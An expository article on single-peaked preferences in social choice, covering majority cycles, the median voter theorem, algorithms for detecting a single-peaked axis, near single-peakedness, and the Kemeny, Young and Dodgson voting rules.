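# Single-peaked preferences and hard problems of collective choice

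## What single-peaked preferences are and why they are assumed

A group's preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed in a line, the same line for everybody, so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. Standard examples are temperatures for a shared room, tax rates, and parties on a left-to-right spectrum. The idea comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions. Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, published it in 1948 as a way out of a difficulty with majority voting. Computer scientists took it up much later, because many voting and grouping problems that are intractable in general become easy when preferences are single-peaked.

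### The majority cycle and the trouble with arbitrary preferences

Suppose three voters rank three options, a, b and c. From best to worst, the first voter ranks them abc, the second bca and the third cab. If they vote on the options in pairs, a majority prefers a to b (voters 1 and 3), b to c (voters 1 and 2), and c to a (voters 2 and 3). So whatever the group chooses, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative.

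The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet described this in 1785, and such cycles are named after him. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each other option when the two are compared directly. The profile above (the list of every participant's preference ranking) has none. The cycle lets whoever sets the agenda determine the outcome. If the group first votes on a against b and then puts the winner up against c, c wins. If it starts with b against c, a wins, and if it starts with a against c, b wins.

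The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other procedure can do much better than pairwise majority voting. In the standard form of his theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), no procedure with three or more options can turn every possible profile into a collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options solely by how people rank those two, and having no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner. If at least three options can win and the rule has to handle every profile, then either one person dictates the outcome or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational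 Social Choice*, think this result is perhaps the more troublesome of the two for voting.

A group may agree on a voting rule and still be unable to work out the result. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Checking for a Condorcet winner meets this standard. With 20 options there are 190 pairs, and each pair takes one pass through the ballots. A procedure that has to inspect every possible collective ranking does not meet it. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need 77 years, or about 1,600 years with 21 options.

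Some problems can be solved without an exhaustive search, but for others there is good reason to think that no shortcut exists. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not it can be found that fast. One such problem is whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two piles with the same total. It is easy to check a proposed split by adding up the piles, but finding one may be much harder. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Such an algorithm would make NP equal to P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which few computer scientists expect. A proof of NP-hardness is therefore the normal reason to stop looking for an algorithm that is fast on every input.

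Both problems come from requiring a method to work on every input. Arrow's theorem concerns procedures that must handle any preference profile, and NP-hardness concerns algorithms that must do so quickly. Arrow argued that a procedure must be ready for all possible tastes if we know nothing about them in advance, but we often do know something. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, the procedure doesn't need to handle the case in which someone wants less.

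### The definition and two other ways to put it

Suppose housemates have to agree on a thermostat setting of 18, 19, 20, 21 or 22 degrees. The axis is the left-to-right order of the options, here from coldest to warmest, and a person's peak is their most preferred option. A ranking is single-peaked on the axis if, whenever option b lies between the peak and option a, the person prefers b to a. A profile, which consists of one ranking from each person, is single-peaked if all its rankings are single-peaked on the same axis.

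A housemate whose peak is 20 must therefore prefer 21 to 22 and 19 to 18. The ranking 20, 21, 19, 22, 18 is single-peaked. So is 20, 19, 18, 21, 22, which would suit someone who minds heat much more than cold. The ranking 20, 22, 21, 19, 18 is not, because 21 lies between 20 and 22 and so must come before 22. Elkind and colleagues note that one would be surprised to meet a politician who ranked an income tax rate of 20% first, 70% second and 40% third.

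The definition doesn't specify how a person compares options on opposite sides of the peak. It uses only the order of the options on the axis, not the distances between them in degrees or percentage points. It also doesn't restrict one person's preferences considered alone, because any single ranking is single-peaked on some axis. Such an axis can be built by placing the favourite first, then adding the other options in order of preference, each at the left or right end of the line so far. The assumption is restrictive because everyone's preferences must be single-peaked on the same axis.

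Proofs in this field switch freely between two equivalent descriptions of single-peaked rankings. A ranking is single-peaked exactly when it has no valley, meaning no three options a, b, c, in that order on the axis, with b ranked below both a and c. Equivalently, for every number k, the person's k best options form an interval of the axis, a stretch without gaps. For the ranking 20, 21, 19, 22, 18, these sets are {20}, {20, 21}, {19, 20, 21}, {19, 20, 21, 22} and all five options. The ranking 20, 22, 21, 19, 18 is not single-peaked, because its second set, {20, 22}, has a gap at 21.

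The three descriptions are equivalent. First, suppose a single-peaked ranking had a valley at b, with a to its left and c to its right. The person prefers a and c to b, so b is not the peak. If the peak is to the left of b, then b lies between the peak and c, so the person prefers b to c, which contradicts the valley. If the peak is to the right, the same argument works with a in place of c. Next, suppose a ranking has no valley but some top-k set contains d and f and misses an option e between them. The person then prefers both d and f to e, which makes e a valley and contradicts the assumption. Finally, suppose every top-k set is an interval, and let b lie between the peak and a. The set of options ranked at or above a is an interval containing the peak and a, so it also contains b, and the person ranks b above a.

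To check for valleys, we only need to inspect sets of three neighbouring options on the axis. If a valley a, b, c has another option x between two of its members, say a and b, then it contains a narrower valley, which is x, b, c if the person prefers x to b, and a, x, b if the person prefers b to x. Repeating this step eventually gives a valley of three neighbours. Several algorithms rely on this shortcut.

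Only the two ends of the axis can come last in a single-peaked ranking. If there are m options, the best m − 1 form an interval, and an interval that leaves out only one option must leave out an end. The profile abc, bca, cab is therefore not single-peaked on any axis, because three different options come last in it. The same reasoning applies to any three options within a longer list, since the one in the middle on the axis can never be ranked last of the three. A single-peaked profile therefore cannot contain this cycle among any three of its options.

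### The median voter theorem

Black's median voter theorem establishes that a Condorcet winner exists when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters n is odd. If the voters are ordered from left to right by their peaks, the middle voter's peak is a Condorcet winner. Excluding one cyclic profile is not enough to prove that such a winner exists.

For the proof, let c be the middle voter's peak and x any option to its left. The middle voter and everyone further along the line have peaks at c or to its right. For each of these voters, c is either their peak or lies between their peak and x, so they prefer c to x. There are (n + 1)/2 of them, which is a majority. If x is to the right of c, the same argument works for the middle voter and everyone earlier in the line.

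Suppose five housemates have peaks at 18, 19, 19, 21 and 22 degrees. The median voter is the third, whose peak is 19, so 19 should beat every other temperature.

| 19 against | Housemates who prefer 19 | Housemates who prefer the other setting |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 |
| 21 | 3 | 2 |
| 22 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 1 |

The last row is undecided because the housemate with peak 21 could prefer either 19 or 22. The winner does not depend on that choice or on how far out the extreme peaks are. The average of the five peaks is 19.8. If the thermostat went higher and the last housemate's peak were 30 instead of 22, the average would rise to 21.4, but the Condorcet winner would still be 19. For the same reason, nobody can gain by exaggerating when the group adopts the median peak, which matters a good deal in choosing locations.

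With an odd number of voters, the majority ranking has no cycles, even below its top place. Suppose majorities preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, with b between a and c on the axis. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter prefers both a to b and c to a. That voter ranks b last of the three, which single-peaked preferences rule out because b lies between the other two. A cycle in the other direction fails in the same way. Majority voting on single-peaked profiles therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to handle every profile.

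The majority ranking may differ from every voter's ranking. For example, if three voters rank four options abcd, bcda and cbad, all single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d, the majority ranking is bcad.

With an even number of voters, majority votes can tie, which weakens the result. The line has two middle voters, and every option from one's peak to the other's is a weak Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats or ties with every other option. Elkind and colleagues give an example with six voters whose peaks are a, a, b, d, d and e on the axis a to e. Options b, c and d are all weak winners, though c is nobody's favourite. Ties can also make the majority ranking intransitive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one voter ranks three options CAB and the other BCA, both single-peaked on the axis B, C, A. Majority voting ties A with B and B with C, yet both voters prefer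 C to A. One standard fix is to add a fixed extra ranking, single-peaked on the same axis, to make the number of ballots odd.

### How strong the assumption is, and when it is plausible

One can count the single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis by filling in the places from the bottom. Last place goes to one of the two ends. Once that option is removed, the place above it goes to one of the two ends of what is left, and so on until a single option remains for first place. With $m$ options, this two-way choice is made $m-1$ times, so $2^{m-1}$ of the $m!$ possible rankings are single-peaked. For five options, that is 16 of 120. Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single peakedness*, tabulated this share as 67% for three options, 33% for four, 13% for five, 4% for six and 1% for seven.

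Preferences are unlikely to be single-peaked by chance. If five voters each ranked five options at random, the chance that all five rankings were single-peaked on a given axis would be one in about 23,700. There are 60 axes that differ by more than a left-right reversal, so the chance that all five rankings were single-peaked on at least one of them is below one in 390. The assumption therefore has to be justified by the subject matter. It is most convincing where people want different amounts of the same quantity, such as a price, a budget or a temperature, and where they place parties on a common left-to-right scale.

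Preferences over a numerical quantity are not always single-peaked, though. A family that would send its children to a well-funded state school, and would otherwise pay for a private one, may want a high school budget most, a low one next, and a middling one least, so its ranking has a valley in the middle. The problem is worse when options differ in two respects at once. Elkind and colleagues place three voters and three options in a plane, let each voter prefer whatever is nearer, and get exactly the rankings abc, bca and cab.

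However, the assumption is less fragile than the counting suggests. Feld and Grofman point out that a majority can behave as if everyone's preferences were single-peaked even when most people's are not, and several empirical studies suggest that majority cycles are rare in real elections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports some evidence that people who discuss a question before voting sometimes move closer to single-peaked preferences. These findings don't justify using an algorithm that needs every ballot to fit the axis, because an electorate without cycles may still contain ballots that make the algorithm fail.

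Group sizes also have a natural order that can serve as the axis. If people are splitting up for a hike and each cares only about how many walk in the same party, the options are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Someone who likes parties of four best may well like three and five next and twenty least. Such preferences are called anonymous because they depend on the size of a group, not on who is in it. A voting rule is anonymous in a different sense, if its outcome does not depend on which person submitted which preference, so two voters could swap ballots without changing the result. Either kind of anonymity can occur without the other. Clubs use anonymous rules to elect committees even though their members care who is elected, and hikers with anonymous preferences may still let the eldest decide who walks with whom.

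### From Black's committees to fast algorithms

Condorcet and others had studied voting procedures long before Black, who at first knew nothing of their work. In *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, first published in 1958, Black (1987) recalled failing to publish an early version in 1947, when he "did not even know that it had a history". Black's article with the single-peaked condition followed in 1948.

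Arrow worked out the equivalent of Black's theorem independently and realised a month later that Black had already published it, according to an abstract by Herrade Igersheim, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS, for a talk at the University of Lausanne. In the summer of 1948 Arrow was at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, where the philosopher Olaf Helmer asked how a country could have a utility function, a numerical measure of preference, as an individual player in a game does. Arrow answered with the impossibility theorem, which was in a RAND report by that September. Both men therefore knew about single-peaked preferences, which avoid the impossibility, before either had the impossibility theorem. Arrow's 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, restated Black's condition in essentially the no-valley form. The two men disputed priority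 bitterly, and the dispute got worse when the journal *Econometrica*, after holding a paper that Black had co-written for a year and a half, asked for a thorough revision in the light of Arrow's new book.

For decades economists and political scientists used single-peakedness mainly to rule out voting cycles and manipulation. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick drew attention to a computational problem in *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won* (1989), where they proved that under a voting rule suggested by Lewis Carroll, it is NP-hard to determine whether a particular candidate has won. They also proposed a class of "impracticality theorems", which state that any fair voting scheme must require excessive computation in the worst case. On the Georgia Tech web page *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi notes that a candidate's term might expire before anyone could establish that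 the candidate had won.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so researchers commonly look for what Elkind and colleagues call "islands of tractability", restricted classes of inputs on which a polynomial-time algorithm exists. For example, splitting a list of numbers into two piles with equal sums is trivial when all the numbers are the same positive number, because it is possible exactly when the list has an even length. That class is too small to be useful. A useful class must be regular enough to help an algorithm and large enough to contain inputs that people actually meet. Social choice theorists since Black had been arguing that single-peaked profiles meet the second condition.

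Computer scientists had already studied single-peaked preferences. In *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*, Conitzer found that when preferences are single-peaked, a voter's ranking can be learned with a number of pairwise questions proportional to the number of options. Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, began the systematic search for voting problems that the restriction makes easier. Walsh considered elections in which some ballots are incomplete and asked which options can still win and which one is already certain to win.

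When the axis is known, it is easy to find which options could still be Condorcet winners. Each voter has a leftmost and a rightmost peak consistent with what they have revealed so far. The possible winners run from the median of the leftmost peaks to the median of the rightmost peaks, and if the two medians coincide, that option is certain to win. Suppose three housemates have declared peaks of 18, 19 and 22, a fourth is known to want something from 19 to 21, and a fifth something from 20 to 22. The leftmost peaks are 18, 19, 19, 20 and 22, with median 19, and the rightmost are 18, 19, 21, 22 and 22, with median 21. So 19, 20 and 21 can still win, and there is no need to ask anyone about the other options.

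The single transferable vote eliminates the option with the fewest first places, round by round, until one has a majority. Walsh showed that if votes carry weights, as in a shareholders' meeting, deciding which options can still win remains NP-hard with only three options, even when all ballots must be single-peaked on a known axis. The proof turns the equal-piles problem into an election, as a small example shows. Let the axis be a, b, c, and let the ballots already cast be bca with weight 47, abc with weight 32 and cba with weight 32. Three voters have yet to vote, with weights 6, 10 and 16, which are twice 3, 5 and 8.

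Candidate b can still lose only by dropping out in the first round, because if a or c drops out instead, its votes pass to b and give b a majority. For b to drop out, a and c must both end up above 47. The late voters have a total weight of 32, so a and c must each get exactly 16 from them. That is possible here because 3 + 5 = 8. In general, it is possible exactly when the numbers can be split into two piles with equal sums, so a fast method for deciding whether b can lose would also be a fast method for deciding whether such a split exists.

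Walsh took the axis as given, and many later algorithms also need it as input. The theorems about majorities don't require knowing the axis, so a single-peaked profile with an odd number of voters has a Condorcet winner even if no one has found the order that makes it single-peaked.

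## Finding the order behind a set of rankings

Many of the fast algorithms for hard voting problems work along the axis option by option, so they can't start without it. But someone who receives a set of rankings often doesn't know which axis, if any, makes them single-peaked.

Trying every axis takes far too long, because m options have m!/2 possible axes (counting a line and its mirror image as one), or about 1.2 × 10^18 for 20 options. Even a polynomial-time test may be too slow to be useful. Elkind and colleagues point out that the user could instead give the original voting problem to a general-purpose solver, such as one for integer linear programming (optimising a linear formula over whole numbers), and accept that it may be very slow in the worst case. The special algorithm saves no time if finding the axis takes longer than running the solver.

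### Ballots as a table of zeros and ones

Bartholdi and Trick published the first polynomial-time test in 1986. It uses the fact that, when ballots are single-peaked, each voter's k best options form an interval of the axis. The test builds a table with a column for each option and a row for each voter and each k. Each row has ones under the voter's k best options and zeros elsewhere. The ballots are single-peaked on some axis exactly when some order of the columns makes the ones in every row consecutive, and that order is the axis. Finding such an order is the consecutive-ones problem, for which Fulkerson and Gross had given a polynomial-time algorithm in 1965 and Booth and Lueker a faster one in 1976.

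Take three ballots on five options: edbca, edcba and decab. They give 15 rows. Rows with a single one or with no zeros exclude nothing, and several others are duplicates, which leaves five sets. With the columns in the order a, c, e, d, b, the ones in each row are consecutive:

| Set of top options | Ballots it comes from | a | c | e | d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, e | all three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
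| b, d, e | edbca | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c, d, e | edcba, decab | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c, d, e | edbca, edcba | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, c, d, e | decab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Options d and e must be neighbours, and b and c must each be next to that pair, so b and c sit on opposite sides of it. The set {b, c, d, e} puts a at one end of the line, and the set {a, c, d, e} puts b at the other, so a is next to c. The sets don't determine the order of d and e, so the ballots fit two axes, a c e d b and a c d e b.

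The drawback is that the table has m²n entries for m options and n voters, while the ballots have only mn. With 20 options and 1,000 voters, the table has 400,000 entries and the ballots have 20,000.

### Placing the options from the outside in

Doignon and Falmagne found a quicker method in 1994. In 2008, Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk's *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity* reduced the running time to a constant multiple of mn, the total size of the ballots. No test that reads every ballot can be faster, apart from the constant factor.

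Only the options at the two ends of the axis can come last on a single-peaked ballot, so the method first collects every option that comes last on at least one ballot. If there are three or more, no axis exists. If there are two, they become the two ends. If there is only one, it goes at the left end, and the method repeats the check on the ballots without it until both ends are filled.

From then on, each new option has to go next to either l, the innermost option already placed on the left, or r, the innermost one on the right. Let x be an option that some voter ranks last among the unplaced options. Suppose a voter ranks l above x, x above r, and some other unplaced option t above x. If x went next to l, it would lie between l and t, both of which the voter prefers to x, and this would make a valley. So x must go next to r. Likewise, x must go next to l if a voter ranks r above x, x above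 l, and some other unplaced option above x. The method fails if one option has to go on both sides, or if two options need the same place.

On the three ballots above, a comes last twice and b once, so a and b are the ends of the axis. Without them the ballots are edc, edc and dec. Since c comes last on all three, it goes next to one of the ends. The first voter prefers both e and b to c, so c can't lie between them and has to go next to a, which that voter ranks below c. Every voter prefers both d and e to b and c, so d and e can go in either order, which gives the same two axes as the table.

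Each round takes a fixed amount of work per ballot if the program stores, for each ballot, a pointer to the lowest unplaced option and a list of each option's rank. There are at most m rounds, so the total work is at most a constant multiple of mn.

A program can derive every valid axis from a single one. A set of options is a common top set if every voter ranks all its members above all other options. Reversing the part of the axis occupied by a common top set gives another valid axis, and Doignon and Falmagne proved that every valid axis can be reached through such reversals. In the example, the common top sets are {d, e} and the full set of options, so there are four valid axes, or two if mirror images count once. Elkind and colleagues give a profile of nine options with four common top sets and therefore 16 valid axes.

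### Two patterns that prove there is no axis

Ballester and Haeringer proved in 2011 that a profile is single-peaked on some axis exactly when it contains neither of two patterns. Whenever the test fails, then, one of these patterns provides a short proof of the failure.

In one pattern that rules out single-peakedness, three voters each rank a different one of three options last, so none of the options can lie in the middle. The rankings abc, bca, cab, which produce a majority cycle, are an example. Another is abc, cba, acb, where a majority prefers a to each of the other options. A profile can therefore have a Condorcet winner even if it is not single-peaked.

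The other pattern needs only two voters and four options. One voter ranks a and d above b, and b above c. The other ranks c and d above b, and b above a, as in the ballots adbc and cdba. Each voter's last choice must be at an end of the axis, so a and c are the ends, with b and d between them. On the axis a b d c, the first voter has a valley at b, between a and d. On a d b c, the second voter has a valley at b, between d and c.

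These patterns show how fragile the property is. Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012), in *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, consider an electorate in which many people vote abcd and many vote dcba. These ballots fit the axis a, b, c, d. If one more voter submits abdc, then a, c and d are each ranked last of the three on some ballot, so no axis fits all the ballots, however many people voted the other two ways.

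### Incomplete ballots and shorter interviews

Many voters rank only a few favourites, or rank some options as equal. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, call such ballots possibly single-peaked if there is a way to fill in the missing comparisons so that all the rankings fit one axis.

The zeros-and-ones table still works for weak orders, which are rankings with ties, in time proportional to m²n. A voter who puts e first, then c and d equal, then a and b equal, contributes the sets {e} and {c, d, e}, and each must be an interval. A ballot that names only a top three is also a weak order, since everything unranked ties for last. So is an approval ballot, which has two levels, and the same test shows whether some axis makes every voter's approved set an interval.

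Partial orders are harder. A voter may prefer a to b and c to d without saying how the two pairs compare, so there are no top sets to put in the table. Fitzsimmons and Lackner proved that recognising possibly single-peaked profiles of partial orders is NP-complete. The problem remains NP-complete even if one voter submits a full ranking. It can be solved in polynomial time if the axis is given, so the hard part is finding the axis.

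If ties mean that a voter is indifferent, a set of rankings can pass the fast test and still have no Condorcet winner. Elkind and colleagues repeat an example by the social choice theorist Peter Fishburn with five voters and the axis a, b, c. One voter ranks them bac, two rank them cba, and two put a first with b and c tied. A majority prefers b to a and a to c, each by three to two, but c beats b by two to one, which makes a cycle.

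Knowing the axis in advance also reduces the number of questions needed to collect a ballot. Conitzer showed that this number grows only in proportion to the number of options, m, using a simple procedure. The voter compares the options at the two ends of the axis, the less preferred one takes the lowest open place in the ranking and is removed from the axis, and this repeats until one option is left. This takes m − 1 questions. The housemate whose ranking of thermostat settings is 20, 21, 19, 22, 18 compares 18 with 22, then 19 with 22, 19 with 21, and 20 with 21. No procedure of yes-or-no questions can always do with fewer, because m − 1 answers distinguish at most 2^(m−1) rankings, which is exactly the number of single-peaked rankings. For arbitrary rankings, the number of questions grows in proportion to m log m. With 20 options, a single-peaked ranking takes 19 questions, while an arbitrary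 ranking takes at least 62 in the worst case.

The procedure can't detect a voter whose preferences don't fit the axis. A voter whose true ranking is 20, 22, 21, 19, 18 would answer four questions honestly, and the procedure would return 20, 21, 22, 19, 18. Its results are therefore only as reliable as the evidence that people's preferences are single-peaked.

### How far a profile is from single-peaked

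Because a single ballot can make a profile fail the test, researchers also measure how much the profile would have to change to pass. Erdélyi and colleagues compare several such distances on an election with 202 voters. One hundred of them vote abcde, another hundred vote edcba, one votes abced and one votes edcab. Together, the two large groups fit only the axis a, b, c, d, e, which the other two ballots don't fit.

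| Smallest change that makes the profile single-peaked | Value in the example | Difficulty of computing it when the axis is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Voters to delete | 2 | NP-hard |
| Options to delete from the whole election | 2 (a and e) | polynomial time |
| Options to delete from any one ballot, chosen separately for each ballot | 1 | NP-hard |
| Swaps of neighbouring options, summed over all ballots | 2 | NP-hard |
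| Extra axes, so that each ballot fits at least one axis | 1 | polynomial time to decide whether one extra axis is enough, NP-complete for any larger fixed number |

Each distance matches a different explanation of why the rankings don't fit a single axis. Deleting voters makes sense if a few people misunderstood the ballot, and deleting options makes sense if a new party has no obvious place on the left-right scale. Deleting options from individual ballots allows for personal friendships and grudges, and adding axes allows for voters who care about different issues.

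The proof that deleting voters is hard starts from vertex cover, a classic NP-hard problem where the task is to pick the fewest points in a network that together touch every line. Elkind and colleagues sketch the translation, which is due to Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger. Each point becomes a voter and each line becomes a trio of options. The voters at the two ends of the line rank different members of the trio last, and everybody else ranks the third member last. This creates the three-voter pattern, and in general the most efficient way to remove it is to delete one of the two end voters. A smallest set of voters to delete is therefore a smallest set of points touching every line.

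An approximate answer is much easier to find. An algorithm can repeatedly find a forbidden pattern and delete all the voters in it until no pattern is left. Each pattern has at most three voters, and any solution has to delete at least one of them, so the algorithm deletes at most three times as many voters as necessary. Elkind and Lackner improved the factor to two in 2014.

*Nearly Group-Separable Elections* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to counting swaps. Either pattern consists of six pairwise preferences, and any repair must reverse at least one of them. The algorithm tries reversing each of the six, looks for a pattern in the result, and repeats until it has used up its budget of d swaps. Its running time is 6^d multiplied by a polynomial. This settles a question that Elkind and colleagues had listed as open, but the algorithm helps only if the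 whole election needs very few swaps. With d = 10 there are about 60 million branches, and when Faliszewski and colleagues timed the same general algorithm on a related restriction, it was slower than trying every possibility.

All of these distances are easy to compute when the axis is given, as it is for tax rates or temperatures. Counting the ballots that don't fit, for example, takes a single pass through them.

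### Whether real ballots fit

The rankings that researchers have collected hardly ever fit a single-peaked order exactly. PrefLib, the standard public library of preference data, contained no single-peaked profile of full rankings when its curators, Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh, described it in 2017.

The evidence on near fits is mixed. Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier (2013), in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, found that ranked ballots from two Irish elections were far from single-peaked on any single axis but nearly single-peaked in two dimensions, where each candidate has a position on two axes. However, two dimensions are a much looser condition than one. Under one definition that Elkind and colleagues analyse, every profile with up to four options is two-dimensionally single-peaked. A good fit in two dimensions also doesn't rule out majority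 cycles. In 2016, Przedmojski found some data sets close to single-peaked on one axis, but these mostly had few options.

In a larger comparison, Faliszewski and colleagues took the 3,685 PrefLib elections with full strict rankings of 3 to 15 options and computed the swap distance from single-peakedness for 3,102 of them. Each of the others exceeded a one-hour time limit. They also computed the distance from group-separability, a restriction under which any set of options splits into two parts such that each voter ranks one part entirely above the other. Elections based on charts were much more often closer to single-peaked, sporting events were mostly closer to group-separable, and data from experiments split roughly in half. A single data set supplies 2,710 elections, so the overall totals are weak evidence about elections in general. An election can also be closer to single-peaked than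 to group-separable without being close to either.

In their tests on artificial elections with 8 options and 96 voters, completely random rankings needed an average of 7.0 swaps per ballot to become single-peaked. The largest possible distance between two rankings of 8 options is 28 swaps. The average was 2.8 when voters and options were random points in a square and everyone preferred whatever was nearer, and 4.3 when the points were in a five-dimensional cube. It was only 0.33 when the ballots were copies of one ranking with a little random noise. An electorate in which everyone agrees is trivially single-peaked, so a low average may reflect consensus among the voters and not any left-right order of the options.

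### Whether a near fit is enough

The obvious objection to this approach is that ballots almost never all fit the axis, so an algorithm that requires them to will rarely be usable. The usual reply is that ballots that nearly fit are common enough, and that algorithms can be adapted to handle them. The strength of this reply depends on how the ballots depart from the axis.

Some profiles that are not single-peaked become so when certain options are grouped together. Suppose a city asks residents to rank proposals for a library, with several sites along Main Street and several designs for each site. Preferences over sites may well be single-peaked, but preferences over designs may not be, because they are a matter of taste. If everyone cares more about the site than the design, the designs for each site appear next to one another on every ballot and can be treated as a single option. A profile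 has single-peaked width k if grouping the options into such blocks, of at most k options each, makes it single-peaked. The width can be computed in polynomial time, and some of the fast algorithms for choosing winners still work when it is small.

Scattered stray ballots are more of a problem. Replacing each ballot with the closest one that fits allows the fast algorithm to run, but may change the winner. Faliszewski and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial elections of each type, under three voting rules: plurality, which counts first places; Borda, which uses average rank; and Copeland, which counts pairwise victories. A substitute election succeeded if it shared at least one winner with the original. The closest single-peaked election was the most reliable substitute under plurality and did well overall, and success was more likely the more structure the original had. But across all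 the substitutes and types of election, the guaranteed success rate was only about one half. That may be good enough for exploring a data set, but probably not for deciding an election.

Another approach is to change the structure instead of the ballots. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová, 2020) replaces the line with a network of options in which each voter's k best options must be connected, for every k. Any set of rankings fits the network that links every option to every other, but a dense network excludes few rankings and so is of little use to an algorithm. The problem is therefore to find a network with as few links as possible. This is NP-hard in general, but it takes polynomial time when a tree (a network without loops) is enough.

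## Choosing one winner under the Kemeny, Young and Dodgson rules

A Condorcet winner is an obvious choice, but majority cycles can leave a group without one. Several voting rules then elect the option closest to being a Condorcet winner. Three of the best known, the Kemeny, Young and Dodgson rules, are very hard to compute for arbitrary ballots but mostly easy for single-peaked ones.

Charles Dodgson, who wrote as Lewis Carroll, proposed the earliest of the three rules in 1876. An option's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring options, summed over all ballots, needed to make it a Condorcet winner, and the option with the lowest score wins. Under the rule that the economist H. Peyton Young proposed in 1977, the score is the smallest number of voters who must be removed for the option to beat or tie with every other. The mathematician John Kemeny's rule, from 1959, chooses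 the ranking of all the options that agrees with the most pairwise judgements, summed over all ballots. The option at the top of a Kemeny ranking is a Kemeny winner.

For all three rules, deciding whether a given option wins is complete for the class $\Theta_2^p$. This means it is as hard as any problem a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get correct answers. Under the Dodgson rule, a list of swaps proves that an option's score is no higher than some number. Proving that the option wins also requires showing that no rival has a lower score, and nobody knows a short way to do that in general.

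With single-peaked ballots and an odd number of voters, the median voter's peak wins under all three rules. It is the Condorcet winner, so it needs no swaps under Dodgson's rule and no deletions under Young's, while every other option needs at least one. It also comes first in the Kemeny ranking, because moving it up past any other option gains more agreements with the ballots than it loses.

*Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2015) shows more generally that a rule's winners are easy to find on single-peaked profiles if the rule elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever such a profile has any. The program doesn't need to know the axis, because it only counts the pairwise majorities and looks for an option that wins them all. Such an option wins whether or not the ballots fit an axis, so a few ballots that don't fit cause no problem unless they leave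 the profile without a Condorcet winner.

### Why the majority ranking is the Kemeny ranking

A ranking would have the most agreements with voters if it matched the majority on every pair of options, but a majority cycle makes this impossible. With the ballots abc, bca and cab, matching every majority would give six agreements out of nine, and no ranking has more than five. In general, finding a Kemeny ranking means choosing which majorities to overrule so that the fewest agreements are lost, which is NP-hard.

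When the number of voters is odd and their ballots are single-peaked, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Any two majorities share a voter, and a cycle would require one such voter to rank a candidate below others on both sides of it, which a single-peaked ballot rules out. The candidates can therefore be put in a single ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair.

Take again the ballots abcd, bcda and cbad, whose majority ranking is bcad.

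| Pair | Majority prefers | Voters who agree |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | b | 2 of 3 |
| a and c | c | 2 of 3 |
| a and d | a | 2 of 3 |
| b and c | b | 2 of 3 |
| b and d | b | 3 of 3 |
| c and d | c | 3 of 3 |

This is also the Kemeny ranking. It agrees with 14 of the 18 pairwise judgements, while the voters' own rankings agree with 12, 13 and 13.

One can also find it by taking medians repeatedly. The three peaks are a, b and c, so b comes first. Removing b leaves the ballots acd, cda and cad, whose median peak is c, so c comes second. Removing c as well leaves ad, da and ad, which puts a ahead of d. Single-peaked ballots stay single-peaked when an option is deleted, so each round has a median winner. A different voter may hold the median position in each round, so the result may not match any ballot.

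The majority ranking is always single-peaked on the same axis as the ballots. Elkind and colleagues give a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin. Let c be the Condorcet winner, and let b lie between c and another option a on the axis. A majority of voters have their peaks at c or on the side of c away from b. All of them prefer b to a, so the majority ranking places b above a.

### Ties when the number of voters is even

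A tied pair adds the same number of agreements whichever option comes first, so if some ranking respects every strict majority, the Kemeny rankings are exactly the rankings that do. Such a ranking exists whenever the ballots are single-peaked. If the number of voters is even, we can find one by adding a ballot that is single-peaked on the same axis and taking the majority ranking of the enlarged profile. The enlarged profile has no ties or cycles because it has an odd number of single-peaked ballots. The extra ballot cannot overturn a strict majority, which leads by at least two votes when the number of voters is even.

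Suppose two voters submit the rankings bac and cba, which are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. Both prefer b to a, and the other two pairs are tied. The rankings bac, bca and cba each match four of the voters' six pairwise preferences, so all three are Kemeny rankings, and b and c are both Kemeny winners. Larger elections can have far more Kemeny rankings. If half the voters rank 20 options from left to right and the other half from right to left, every pair ties and all 2.4 × 10^18 possible rankings are equally good. A program can still quickly find one Kemeny ranking and check whether a given option comes first in any of them.

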